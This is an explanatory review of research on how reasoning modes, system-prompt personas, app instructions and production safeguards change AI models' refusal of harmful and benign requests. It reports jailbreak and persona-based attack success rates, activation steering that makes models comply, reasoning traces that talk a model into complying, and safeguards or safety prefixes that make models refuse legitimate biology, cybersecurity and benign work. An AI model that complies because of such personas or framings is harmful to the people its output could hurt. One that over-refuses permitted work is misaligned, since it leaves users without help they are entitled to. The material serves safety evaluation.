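SafeRBench shows the same gap within a single study. Qwen3-8B gave no explicit refusal to 70% of the requests, but its answers averaged only about 10 out of 100 for risk. If reasoning leads a model to replace short refusals with careful, harmless answers, a judge that counts refusals will record a decline in safety. A judge that scores how usable the answers are could also record a decline if reasoning makes harmful answers more detailed but no more frequent.

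The requests also differ. WildJailbreak's include pretexts that a reasoning model can use to interpret them as benign. Gao and colleagues chose theirs by topic and severity, which may have made them plainer and easier to check against a rule. This difference would explain the two Qwen3 results, but not why Grok became much harder to manipulate with reasoning on, even though the multi-turn attacks included role-play and reworded versions of refused requests.

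So differences between the models probably matter too. The most obvious candidate is whether the developer trained the reasoning to consider safety or mainly to solve problems. A model rewarded in training for finding a solution to every maths problem might treat a dangerous request as another problem to solve. None of these comparisons tests this directly, since that would take two models that differ only in how the developer trained their reasoning.

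### How much the reasoning decides

The study by Ri and colleagues is the most careful of these comparisons because it covers benign requests and repeats each one many times. They used 2,500 harmful requests and 2,885 benign requests that resemble harmful ones. They tested four models with 7 to 20 billion parameters: Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think from the Allen Institute for AI, Phi-4-Reasoning from Microsoft, and GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI.

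Each model answered each request 32 times with reasoning and 32 times without. Four safety classifiers voted on whether each answer was a refusal, and the majority result over the 32 answers became the label for that request in that mode. Repeating each request 32 times removes most of the random variation, but a request that the model refuses about half the time could still change label by chance.

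Between 70% and 97% of requests kept the same label whether reasoning was on or off, depending on the model and the type of request. No model improved on both harmful and benign requests. The table gives each model's rates with reasoning on and shows whether reasoning raised or lowered them.

| Model | Harmful requests answered | Benign requests refused | Effect of reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 86.9% | 6.0% | Helps more |
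| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 70.6% | 21.2% | Helps more |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 47.3% | 38.5% | Helps more |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 26.5% | 44.9% | Refuses more |

With reasoning on, three of the models refused fewer requests, both harmful and benign, and the fourth, GPT-OSS-20B, refused more of both. Someone who tested only harmful requests would therefore have concluded that reasoning makes GPT-OSS-20B safer and Qwen3-8B more dangerous, while someone who tested only benign requests would have judged Qwen3-8B improved and GPT-OSS-20B worse. When Ri and colleagues used a more lenient measure, which counted any shift in the refusal rate, Phi-4-Reasoning became a mild exception, but the overall conclusion didn't change.

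Researchers also varied how much the models reasoned, either by cutting the reasoning short or by forcing it to continue past its natural end. More reasoning generally pushed each model further in its usual direction, but forcing it past the natural end made little difference.

#### A decision visible at the first token

Ri and colleagues then asked when the model settles on refusing or helping. A model computes a long list of internal numbers for each token it reads or writes. They trained a probe, a simple classifier, to predict whether the final answer would be a refusal from the numbers for the first token of the reasoning trace.

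The probe distinguished a request the model went on to refuse from one it went on to answer 84% to 95% of the time, depending on the model. On single requests, its accuracy was between 76% and 88%, with refusals and answers weighted equally. A probe given only the word itself did barely better than chance, so the signal didn't come from a telltale opening such as "Okay". The signal was weak while the model read most of the request and rose sharply near the end of the prompt, just before the reasoning began.

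The probe might be detecting features of a request that reliably lead the reasoning to a particular conclusion, so its ability to predict the outcome doesn't necessarily mean that the outcome was fixed before the reasoning began. Similarly, a teacher can often predict which maths problems a pupil will get wrong, even though the pupil's answers still depend on their working.

Experiments that interfere with the reasoning trace are more informative. For each request, Ri and colleagues sampled eight traces, cut each at several points, and sampled eight final answers from every cut. They scored the disagreement among those eight answers as 4*q*(1 − *q*), where *q* is the share that refused. The score is 0 if all eight agree and 1 if they split evenly, and it would average 0.875 if each answer were a coin flip. With only the first 20% of the trace, the models averaged less than 0.2, about what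 a 95-to-5 split would give, so the start of the trace largely determined whether the model refused.

They also looked for points where the trace appears to switch between leaning towards refusing and leaning towards helping. Three frontier models labelled every sentence in a sample of traces as leaning one way, leaning the other, or neutral. Between 15% and 34% of the traces switched at least once. To test whether a switch affected the final answer, the researchers sampled 100 answers from just before it and 100 from just after. Between 71% and 92% of the switches had no statistically significant effect, and about three quarters came when at least 95% of the sampled answers already agreed. The switches that did have an effect nearly always moved the answer in the same direction as the text.

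This weakens the self-jailbreak explanation. A trace that goes from "this is harmful" to "but it could be educational" looks like a model persuading itself to comply. If most such shifts don't change the answer, Mao and colleagues' figure of nearly 80% overstates how often reasoning is the cause. Their comparison of reasoning on and off still holds, because the toggle changes the prompt before the trace begins and can therefore affect the decision even if very little of the later reasoning does.

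A better start to the trace might make a model safer, and one published defence begins every trace with the sentence "Let's think about safety first." When Ri and colleagues tried it, the share of harmful requests that Olmo answered fell from 70.6% to 30.7%, but the share of benign requests it refused rose from 21.2% to 49.1%. The other three models also answered fewer harmful requests and refused more benign ones, though the changes were smaller in two of them. The sentence made the models more cautious but no better at telling harmful requests from benign ones.

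All four models in the study are small by current standards, and frontier models may use their reasoning differently. The drop in successful attacks on Grok could be a real gain in judgement or a larger version of what happened to GPT-OSS-20B. Distinguishing the two would require testing Grok on benign requests.

### Low, medium and high effort

Graded effort settings avoid one weakness of the toggle. Every level involves some reasoning, so the comparison doesn't depend on how completely "off" disables it. In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026) used these settings to study requests whose harm isn't visible at first. They split 100 harmful requests into pieces that a model had to combine to work out the request. In some versions, they scattered the pieces through thousands of tokens of unrelated text from books.

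The table shows the share of safe responses from two OpenAI open-weight models. A response counted as unsafe only if the judge gave it the highest of five harm scores, so some "safe" responses may contain partial help.

| Effort | gpt-oss-120b, no added text | gpt-oss-120b, 64,000 tokens | gpt-oss-20b, 16,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 72% | 12% | 7% |
| Medium | 91% | 40% | 60% |
| High | 92% | 63% | 76% |

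More effort helped a lot in every case, though the gains generally shrank as effort increased. With no added text, gpt-oss-120b gained 19 points from low to medium effort and one point from medium to high. The smaller model gained 53 points as its average trace grew from 311 characters at low effort to 1,949 at medium, then 16 points from a slightly larger increase to 3,884 at high. In the longest texts, however, high effort still scored 23 points above medium, so the best setting depends on how hard the harm is to spot.

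The traces of gpt-oss-20b suggest why. In 72.7% of all its responses at low effort, the model failed by putting the pieces together without recognising the result as harmful. At high effort, that share fell to 13.0%. The share of responses in which it recognised the harm but still helped, with a warning, fell less, from 20.3% to 10.0%.

Extra reasoning can help a model that hasn't noticed the harm, but it helps less when the model notices the harm and complies anyway, which is how most of the failures that Mao and colleagues examined happened. This difference may explain some of the conflict between the studies. Fu and colleagues treat the reasoning traces as suggestive evidence, because no one altered the traces to see whether the model's behaviour changed.

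The effort experiment, like the Grok one, included no benign requests. In Ri and colleagues' tests, GPT-OSS-20B refused benign requests more often with reasoning on, so some of the gain from higher effort could reflect a greater tendency to refuse any request. Fu and colleagues also cite attacks that target the reasoning itself and weaken a model's safety, so a benefit measured on other requests may not hold against such attacks.

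A model's published ranking can also depend partly on the reasoning effort level its developer or tester chose. Fu and colleagues compared 15 models at their standard settings, and gpt-oss-120b's scores there match its medium-effort results. On the longest texts, it averaged 40% and ranked ninth. With the other models' scores unchanged, it would have ranked 14th at low effort and third at high effort.

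### Reasoning models against other models

Comparing a reasoning model with a different model that doesn't reason is a much weaker test than switching reasoning on in the same model, because two models usually also differ in training data, size and safety training. In Fu and colleagues' longest texts, the average share of safe responses was 60% for Qwen3-Next-80B-Thinking, 45% for Kimi K2 Thinking and 15% for Gemini 3 Pro, all of which reason before answering. It was 34% for GPT-4o mini and 16% for GPT-4.1, two older OpenAI models that don't. Whether the reasoning model looks safer therefore depends on which two models are compared.

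A model labelled "non-reasoning" may still reason at length. Alibaba released Qwen3-4B-Instruct as a model without a reasoning mode, but it wrote nearly 10,000 tokens per answer on the competition problems in the *Path-Lock Expert* tests and solved 63% of them. The hybrid Qwen3-4B solved 23% with reasoning off. A safety comparison that used the Instruct model as its non-reasoning example could therefore include a lot of reasoning on both sides.

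The same problem affects products that companies sell as separate "instant" and "thinking" versions. Unless the developer confirms that both run on the same weights, a difference in their safety scores could come from the reasoning, the training, or both.

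## Do personas in the system prompt weaken refusals?

Many personas weaken refusals, sometimes by a lot. In the most thorough recent test, giving four models a careless personality raised their rate of harmful answers from 3–11% to 35–47%. Most of the more pleasant personalities also raised it, by smaller amounts. But the effect varies widely between models, and some refuse more often with a persona than without one. Nearly all the evidence comes from open-weight models and older or cheaper commercial ones.

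A persona in a system prompt can describe the user (a nurse, say), the assistant's manner (warm and organised), or a character for the model to play, who may be malicious. Knowing that the user is a nurse can be a good reason to change an answer, but a cheerful manner doesn't justify helping to build a bomb. An operator who assigns a malicious character has asked for a nastier tone, but instructions for causing harm are just as usable when the character gives them.

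### ChatGPT in 2023

Deshpande, Murahari and colleagues (2023) ran an early large study of this question, *Toxicity in CHATGPT*. They told gpt-3.5-turbo, the model then available through the ChatGPT API, to speak exactly like one of 90 personas, including politicians, dictators, athletes, and plain descriptions such as "a bad person". Then they asked it to say something, usually something bad, about countries, religions, professions and other subjects.

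A classifier scored each response from 0 to 1 for toxicity, meaning rude or disrespectful language. The researchers kept the highest of five scores for each combination. They also measured how often the model answered requests for toxic language instead of declining.

| Persona | Toxicity | Chance of answering |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.11 | 13% |
| A good person | 0.06 | 17% |
| A normal person | 0.14 | 38% |
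| Businesspeople (average) | 0.15 | 52% |
| Dictators (average) | 0.40 | 86% |
| A bad person | 0.62 | 96% |
| A terrible person | 0.64 | 94% |

The study became known for finding that a persona could make ChatGPT up to six times as toxic (a rise from 0.11 to 0.64). The last column matters more for refusals. With the businessperson persona, the model was barely more toxic than with no persona but answered four times as often, so the toxicity scores reflect little of that change.

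It's not very surprising that a model told to imitate a terrible person says terrible things when asked. Insulting a country is also much less harmful than explaining how to attack one, so these results don't show that the model would have given dangerous instructions under the same personas.

### The same method on four Chinese models

In *Evaluating Chinese Large Language Models*, Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026) translated these personas into Chinese, dropped the ones they considered unsuitable, and gave the rest to four commercial models. They asked the models to comment on 240 social groups, in wordings ranging from "say something good" to "say something toxic", and collected more than 1.4 million responses.

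The effect on refusals depended on the model. This table compares the simplest personas with no persona at all:

| Model | "A good person" | "A normal person" | Negative personas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Turbo | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| Ernie 4.5 Turbo | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| DeepSeek-V3 | More refusals | More refusals | More refusals |
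| Hunyuan-Standard | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals | More refusals |

In Qwen, "a good person" reduced refusals more than the negative personas did. DeepSeek may be the exception partly because it seldom refused anyway, so its refusal rate could not fall much. In one part of the study, it initially refused only about 7% of requests, compared with almost 50% for Hunyuan.

Negative personas made the language of all four models more toxic, including the two that refused more often. Both can happen because Liu and colleagues scored toxicity only for requests that the model answered. With a nasty persona, DeepSeek refused more often, but the answers it did give were more toxic. A higher refusal rate is therefore not enough to show that a persona is harmless.

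They also report that toxicity rose more than 40-fold in one case with Ernie, compared with sixfold in ChatGPT. Ernie's toxicity without a persona was close to zero, so even a modest score with one gives a large ratio. For Hunyuan, the ratios mostly stayed near 1.

A request counted as refused only if the model declined it all three times, and the classifier that detected refusals was trained only on Qwen's responses. It may miss the way other models phrase a refusal, so the refusal figures are more reliable for comparisons within one model than between models.

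### Twenty-five personalities and 380 harmful requests

For requests that are dangerous and not just offensive, the best evidence comes from *Persona Non Grata* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026). They built personas from the Big Five, the personality traits psychologists commonly use: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Ten personas set one trait high or low, ten combined several traits, four represented "dark" personalities such as narcissism and psychopathy, and one was neutral on every trait.

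Each profile was a description of about 50 words in the system prompt. The published examples are mostly lists of adjectives and contain nothing about ignoring rules. The researchers sent about 380 harmful requests in eight areas, including medicine, fraud, hacking and violence, and used Llama Guard 3 to label the responses. They ran everything three times at temperature 0. The rates barely changed between runs, so random sampling doesn't explain the differences between personas.

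The table shows attack success rates.

| Model | Neutral profile | Average of the other 24 | Worst persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.3% | 17.3% | 41.4% (low conscientiousness) |
| Gemma 3 27B | 10.7% | 31.6% | 53.3% (psychopathy) |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 2.8% | 25.2% | 41.7% (narcissism) |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 4.3% | 28.9% | 48.3% (psychopathy) |

On both Qwen models, all 24 personas had a higher attack success rate than the neutral profile. On Llama and Gemma, all but high agreeableness did. Some of the personas that raised the rate don't seem malicious. On Llama, a quiet, introverted personality raised it from 3.3% to 20.9%, and an anxious one raised it to 31.3%.

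These rates probably overstate how often the models helped. Li and colleagues sorted the failures by type and found that 38% of the "unsafe" responses to violent requests were refusals. But for hacking and misinformation, most failures were a disclaimer followed by the help the user wanted.

#### Which personas are dangerous?

The personas ranked in a similar order from safest to most dangerous on every model. Rank correlation is 1 when two models give the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. It was 0.96 for the two Qwen models, which share a developer and a generation, and 0.71 to 0.76 between families. A persona that is dangerous on one model is therefore more likely to be dangerous on another, but testing one model doesn't replace testing the other.

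One persona shows why. The "Calm Authority" profile combines high conscientiousness, high agreeableness and low neuroticism, and each of these was fairly safe alone:

| Profile | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 27B | Qwen3.5 9B | Qwen3.5 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High conscientiousness | 5.4% | 19.3% | 7.7% | 8.3% |
| High agreeableness | 2.7% | 7.0% | 10.2% | 10.3% |
| Low neuroticism | 5.9% | 14.5% | 5.0% | 6.0% |
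| Conscientious and agreeable | 3.7% | 12.3% | 7.5% | 6.8% |
| All three ("Calm Authority") | 14.7% | 47.8% | 37.2% | 43.5% |

It isn't obvious why adding "calm" to a kind and careful persona makes the assistant so much worse. An operator who checked each trait separately, or judged the persona by how pleasant it sounds, would have approved the combination.

The name of a persona also matters. The narcissism and Machiavellianism profiles had identical trait settings and differed mainly in the label, yet narcissism was worse by 11.5 points on Llama and Machiavellianism was worse by 11.4 points on Gemma.

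#### What changed the effect

Adding five harmless exchanges in which the assistant spoke in character cut the average attack success rate from 31.6% to 2.8% on Gemma and from 17.3% to 5.9% on Llama, but by only three to six points on the Qwen models. Neutral examples without a persona also made Llama slightly safer than it was with no examples, so some of the improvement comes from seeing ordinary, harmless conversation. A persona might therefore weaken refusals most at the start of a chat, but the researchers tested only single requests, so their results can't confirm this.

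Two 32-billion-parameter reasoning models, QwQ-32B and a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, were also vulnerable, with attack success rates of 23.3% and 21.5% across ten of the profiles. Nobody ran them with reasoning off, so reasoning may still have lowered these rates.

The study used deliberately extreme profiles, which makes effects easier to detect. The milder personality presets in consumer apps could well have smaller effects. The study also didn't measure over-refusal, so a persona with a low attack success rate could just have made the model more cautious about all requests, including harmless ones.

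### Changing the personality from inside

Li and colleagues also gave the models the same personalities without any description, by activation steering. This method changes a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while it processes text. It has three steps:

1. Feed the model 200 pairs of matched sentences, in which one sentence shows a high level of a trait and the other a low level.
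2. Average the differences between the activations for the two sentences. The result is a direction *v* that stands for the trait.
3. While the model writes its answer, add that direction to its activations in several layers.

For a persona with several traits, the activations *h* become

h′ = h + α Σₜ dₜvₜ

where dₜ is +1 for a high level of trait *t* and −1 for a low level, and α sets the strength. The main experiment used α = 1.

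Steering requires access to the model's internals. The developer has this access, and so does anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own machines. Ordinary users can't select steering in an app, and operators normally can't select it through an API. The results matter mainly to people who customise open-weight models this way.

The last two columns show the conscientious and agreeable persona, which Li and colleagues call the "Conscientious Cooperator".

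| Model | All personas, prompted | All personas, steered | Cooperator, prompted | Cooperator, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.3% | 61.8% | 3.7% | 81.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 31.6% | 10.8% | 12.3% | 11.5% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 25.2% | 9.4% | 7.5% | 23.5% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 28.9% | 3.5% | 6.8% | 1.5% |

On Llama, the conscientious persona was among the safest when set by a prompt but the most dangerous when induced by steering the model's activations. The steered model's harmful answers were organised and on topic, so gibberish doesn't explain the judge's ratings. The proposed explanation is that Llama's internal direction for conscientiousness points partly away from its direction for refusal.

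Stronger expression of the personality under steering can't easily explain why steering and prompting rank the personas so differently. The researchers had another model rate how strongly the personality showed in answers to everyday questions, and steering at α = 1 was the closest overall match to prompting. They also tried weaker steering on five personas. At α = 0.25, the average attack success rate was only 11.3%, but the five still ranked in nearly the reverse of their order under prompting.

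The evidence that the whole ranking of personas reverses between prompting and steering is weaker. Over all 24 personas on Llama, the rank correlation between the two methods was −0.37, which could be chance (p = 0.07). On Gemma it was slightly positive. The cooperator result also appeared in the distilled DeepSeek-R1, where steering gave a rate of 60.0%, compared with 28.8% for the neutral profile. It did not appear in QwQ.

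Gemma and the larger Qwen model look almost immune to steering, since their steered averages are about the same as their neutral rates under prompting. They may be more robust, but the researchers matched steering strength to prompting only on Llama, and the same α could have been too weak in the other models.

So a prompt-based test can miss danger from steering, and on three of these four models a steering-only test would have missed most of the danger from prompts. An operator has to test a persona with the method the product will use.

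### Refusal counts with and without a persona

Evidence on Western commercial models is more limited. In *PersonaHate*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) used personas to generate hate speech for training detection software, and counted how often three models refused. All three models are old by current standards.

| Model | Refused direct requests | Refused requests with a persona |
|---|---|---|
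| GPT-4o mini | 96.2% | 29.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 79.9% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 100% | 87.7% |

The large fall in refusals combines the effects of the persona and the fictional framing, because the prompts with a persona also presented the task as fiction. The persona was also a character for the model to write about, rather than an identity for the assistant.

The persona prompts and the direct requests may also have asked for different things, which would make the comparison unfair. Zhang and colleagues say the comparison used 3,400 prompts per condition, but the persona figures match, to the decimal, the refusal rates in their full run of 155,380 prompts per model. Half of the prompts in the full run asked for *positive* views of a group, but the paper elsewhere describes direct requests as asking for negative content.

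If the persona figures do come from the full run, GPT-4o mini still became much more willing to answer hostile requests. Even if all its refusals were of hostile requests, it refused at most 59% of those, down from 96.2%. Gemini answered only 20.1% of all prompts and Claude only 12.3%, so all their answers could have been to requests for positive views. The counts for those two models may therefore not show any weakening on hostile requests.

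### When a persona causes refusals

The case against worrying about personas comes from research on models refusing harmless requests. In *No for Some, Yes for Others*, Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025) tested 15 personas defined by gender, race, religion or disability on 16 open-weight models. The models had to judge whether one sentence followed from another, or rate how polite or offensive a text was. The researchers also varied the wording of the prompt in nine ways to compare the persona's influence with that of other factors.

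The choice of model mattered most, followed by the task, the persona and the wording. False refusals averaged 1.4% on the logic task and 14.7% on the offensiveness task. In two of the three model families, they nearly disappeared in later versions. These are the rates for offensiveness, with a persona, in models of similar size:

| Family | Earlier model | Later model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | 76.5% (Llama 2 7B) | 6.1% (Llama 3.1 8B) |
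| Qwen | 17.3% (Qwen1.5 32B) | 0% (Qwen2.5 32B) |
| Gemma | 0.2% (Gemma 7B) | 13.2% (Gemma 2 9B) |

Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues conclude that persona effects weaken as models improve, and that earlier research may have overestimated them. Llama 2 13B refused 87% of the offensiveness requests with a persona and about 75% without one. Researchers who tested only this model, and only with personas, could easily have overestimated the effect by blaming the persona for refusals that would have happened anyway.

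The conclusion doesn't fit every model. Qwen1.5 32B and Gemma 2 9B almost never refused without a persona, so the persona accounted for nearly all of their refusals. Gemma also got worse between versions.

The personas were unusual because each was a third party whose opinion the model had to predict. The prompts asked, for example, how a Black person would label a text. Some refusals may have been attempts to avoid stereotyping that person. This would help explain why the refusal rate, averaged over the politeness and offensiveness tasks, was 14.7% for a Black persona and 4.2% for an able-bodied one.

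These findings are consistent with the results on harmful requests. Llama 3.1 8B, which was in both studies, rarely refused harmless labelling tasks when it was given a demographic persona, but its attack success rate rose fivefold on average when it was given a personality profile. Attack success rates rose even more steeply for the Qwen3.5 models, which are newer than any that Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues tested. Better models may have stopped refusing harmless tasks when the persona is a Muslim or a transgender woman, without becoming any harder to persuade to comply with harmful requests.

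Neither study measured refusals of both harmful and benign requests with the same personas, so it's unclear whether a careless persona makes a model less cautious about everything or specifically worse at recognising harm. The five studies also leave out personas that describe the user. Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2024), cited by Li and colleagues, examined those in only one model. Experiments that give the model a narcissist or dictator persona can't show whether "the user is a nurse" changes refusals only where it should.

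## Do apps, creative modes and personality presets behave like the model that was tested?

An app can behave quite differently from the model inside it. Anthropic has tested several Claude models both through the bare API and with its consumer app's instructions, and they were safer with the instructions. For single harmful requests, the difference was between one and three percentage points. For long conversations about suicide and self-harm, it was 21 points for one model and 38 for another. The app tests didn't include filters that real users encounter, or modes that people choose from a menu, such as a storyteller or a sarcastic friend.

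### Claude with and without its app

The figures come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, a report on abilities and safety published with the model in July. Testers sent each model requests through the API without a system prompt, and also tested it with a nearly final version of the system prompt it gets on claude.ai, the consumer app. The requests covered 16 areas of Anthropic's usage policy in seven languages. One set was harmful, and the other was about sensitive subjects but appropriate to answer.

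| Model | Harmless responses, API | Harmless responses, app | Over-refusal, API | Over-refusal, app |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 96.34% (± 0.16) | 98.54% (± 0.14) | 0.09% (± 0.02) | 0.47% (± 0.08) |
| Sonnet 5 | 96.65% (± 0.15) | 99.20% (± 0.07) | 0.59% (± 0.05) | 1.54% (± 0.10) |
| Fable 5 | 96.94% (± 0.21) | 98.51% (± 0.14) | 0.01% (± 0.01) | 0.49% (± 0.07) |
| Opus 4.8 | 97.46% (± 0.13) | 98.79% (± 0.09) | 0.35% (± 0.04) | 0.55% (± 0.06) |

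With the app's prompt, Opus 5 helped with about 15 of every 1,000 harmful requests, down from 37 on the API. It also wrongly refused about 5 of every 1,000 benign requests, up from 1. If an app receives more than about six sensitive but benign requests for every harmful one, the wrongful refusals the prompt adds outnumber the harmful answers it prevents. The prompt could still be worth using, because a wrongful refusal usually does much less harm than help with something dangerous.

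All four models were safer in the app than on the API, but their ranking changed. Opus 4.8 had the highest harmless response rate on the API and Sonnet 5 had the highest in the app, both by more than the margin of error. An operator who chose Sonnet 5 for its app score and then ran it without a system prompt would have got safer responses from Opus 4.8. Sonnet 5 also refused more benign requests than any other model in both configurations, so some of its lead in the app may come from general caution.

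The app's prompt made no difference where the harm was unmistakable. Opus 5 scored 100% on single harmful requests about child safety with and without it. The model's lower API score came mainly from requests about illegal drugs and disordered eating, where it sometimes gave too much practical detail, such as personal numeric targets for someone with signs of an eating disorder. On disordered eating, the app's prompt raised the model's harmless response rate from 96.89% to 99.67%.

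Two months later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, the September upgrade, reported a slightly lower harmless response rate than for Opus 5, again mainly because of requests about illegal drugs.

#### Long conversations

Anthropic also tested whether the models stay safe over a whole conversation. Its policy experts wrote descriptions of a user's persona, goals and tactics, and an older Claude model played that user. A conversation counted as appropriate only if the tested model behaved well throughout. The table shows the share of appropriate conversations.

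| Model | Self-harm, API | Self-harm, app | Child safety, API | Child safety, app |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 69% (± 9) | 90% (± 9) | 86% (± 4) | 99% (± 2) |
| Sonnet 5 | 63% (± 10) | 90% (± 6) | 88% (± 3) | 96% (± 2) |
| Fable 5 | 58% (± 14) | 96% (± 6) | 88% (± 5) | 96% (± 3) |
| Opus 4.8 | 61% (± 10) | 85% (± 7) | 89% (± 3) | 96% (± 2) |

The margins of error are wide, especially for self-harm, but every model improved by more than they can easily explain. Tests that use single messages barely show the difference between the API and the app. On single self-harm requests, Opus 5 scored 99.28% on the API and 100% in the app.

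A conversation could count as inappropriate even if the model didn't help someone hurt themselves. Opus 5 tended to write long, winding replies that could overwhelm a person in crisis. It sometimes speculated about a diagnosis or suggested substitutes for self-harm that clinicians dispute. In the child safety conversations, it treated a request to research grooming tactics as well intentioned and gave a detailed answer framed as prevention. It refused once later messages made bad intent clearer.

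These problems appeared mostly on the API. Before the release, Anthropic rewrote parts of the claude.ai prompt to deal with the self-harm problems, for instance by telling the model not to name methods and to keep replies short where appropriate. The app's score therefore partly measures how well the company fixed failures it had already found. Real conversations may go wrong in ways that neither the simulated users nor the new instructions covered, so the improvement there could be smaller.

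#### How much is due to the system prompt?

For Opus 5, the comparison changes two settings at once. The API figures combine runs with and without reasoning, while the app figures all come from runs with reasoning, because the app offers the model only in that mode.

If the system prompt had no effect and the two kinds of API run counted equally, Opus 5 would have scored 98.54% on harmful requests with reasoning on and 94.14% with it off. It is quite plausible that reasoning alone caused a gap of 4.4 points, given how much it changed the results of other models. For the self-harm conversations, the two scores would have to be 90% and 48%. That would be an extreme effect, although reasoning did make a difference of about that size in multi-turn attacks on Grok 4.1 Fast.

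If Fable 5 always reasons, as its successor Fable 5.2 does, then only the system prompt changed between its two configurations. Its self-harm score still rose from 58% to 96%, so most of the improvement in long conversations probably comes from the instructions. The relative effects of instructions and reasoning are much less certain for single requests to Opus 5.

### What the live app adds

The claude.ai figures cover the model with the app's prompt, but not the rest of the app. Anthropic switched off its production safeguards for these tests, including the classifiers that check conversations as they happen.

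| Part of the configuration | API figures | App figures | Live app |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | None | Nearly final version | Current version |
| Reasoning (Opus 5) | On and off, combined | On | On |
| Production safeguards | Off | Off | On |

With the safeguards on, the live app should help with fewer harmful requests than the tests suggest. It may also block more harmless ones, possibly many more. Fable 5's over-refusal rate on the bare API was 0.01%. At launch, Anthropic warned that the safeguards would sometimes catch harmless requests, and said they triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. The two numbers aren't directly comparable, since a session can contain many requests and some of the blocks were correct. Still, anyone who saw only the 0.01% figure would expect far fewer interruptions than users got.

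Claude.ai is open only to adults, but businesses can serve minors through the API if they add their own safeguards. A 13-year-old could therefore use Claude in a homework app whose operator wrote the system prompt, and neither column of Anthropic's results covers that app. Anthropic encourages operators to add protections comparable to its own prompt if their users may include children, people in distress or bad actors.

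An operator's product could also be less safe than the bare API that was tested. Most operators write a system prompt, and a persona in it can weaken refusals, as Li and colleagues found with open-weight models.

Safeguards also change while the model stays the same. In 2026, US export controls took Fable 5 off the market for a time after the discovery of a jailbreak, a technique for getting round a model's refusals. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reported on 1 July that the returning product had a new classifier that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases. A jailbreak test from before the ban would have been a poor guide to the product available in July.

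### One model sold as two products

Products built on the same model can have different safeguards, as Claude Fable and Claude Mythos do. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes them as the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Organisations that need help in those fields can apply for Mythos through a verification programme. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026) says the only difference is that Mythos has more permissive safeguards.

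On the bare API, the earlier versions of the pair, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, scored almost the same. Mythos 5 gave harmless responses to 97.09% of harmful requests and Fable 5 to 96.94%, a difference within the error margins. In the self-harm conversations, Mythos 5 scored 54% and Fable 5 scored 58%, with margins of 14 points each. The testers had switched off the production safeguards for both, so they were in effect testing the same model twice. The scores therefore don't show whether lifting the safeguards makes responses less safe, but the small differences are a rough guide to how much such scores vary by chance.

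Outside testers of Fable 5 had the opposite problem, because they couldn't remove the safeguards. When a safeguard blocked a request, the older Opus 4.8 could answer in Fable's place. The clearest case in *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* is *Agents' Last Exam*, a benchmark of long tasks. The benchmark's evaluators found that Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks. The system had flagged science questions as biology or cybersecurity and switched to Opus 4.8 partway through. It recorded the switch in a separate log entry, so a tester who read only the responses could have credited Fable with Opus 4.8's work.

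The 35% is about seven times the upper limit Anthropic gave for sessions at launch. The two figures count different things, but the type of work probably explains much of the gap. A biologist's ordinary questions resemble the ones the safeguards screen for, so an average over all users is a poor guide to a biologist's experience. Vals AI, another testing firm, saw refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions.

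Testers also had to decide how to score a blocked request:

- Artificial Analysis counted the fallback model's answers, which gave a blended score for two models.
- Vals AI published one score that included the fallback answers and another that treated every refusal as a failure.
- The evaluators of *Agents' Last Exam* also looked separately at the tasks that Fable had completed alone.

The blended score is closest to what a user of the product with fallback gets. The score for tasks that Fable completed alone is a better measure of Fable itself, but only on the kinds of work that don't trigger the safeguards. Safety testers also have to choose between measuring the product and measuring Fable alone. If Fable's safeguards stop a dangerous request and Opus 4.8 then answers it, the outcome depends on how safe Opus 4.8 is.

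*The Cage Is in the Table Now*, by the software blogger paddo (2026), reports that in Anthropic's own attack tests of Fable 5.1, every successful attack ran on the fallback model, which is where the safeguards send the most dangerous requests. Testing Fable alone would have missed all of those successes. The fallback model isn't necessarily easier to fool, though, because it faces more of the attacks that could succeed.

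The safeguards also hinder legitimate users. According to paddo, Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points below Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, because the cybersecurity safeguards interfered with tasks unrelated to cybersecurity.

### The dispute over voting answers

The difference between the API and the app became a subject of public argument before the US midterm elections of November 2026. Innovating for the Public Good (IFPG), a nonprofit, had commissioned a test of seven AI products, including ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot and Gemini. The researchers took common questions from Google's search suggestions and asked the products those questions about 63 closely fought races.

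Gardner (2026) reported in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* that 13.9% of the October answers about how to vote were wrong or outdated. In 5.9%, the mistake could have misled a voter, for example about a deadline. On voting questions, Claude's answers were wrong or outdated about one time in three, Copilot's one in four and ChatGPT's one in ten.

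McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, reported on misleading chatbot answers to voters for NPR, the US public radio network. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) summarises the companies' replies to NPR. Anthropic's spokesperson said IFPG had done part of its research through an API, so some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. IFPG answered that it had separately checked Claude's API responses against its web responses and found them comparable.

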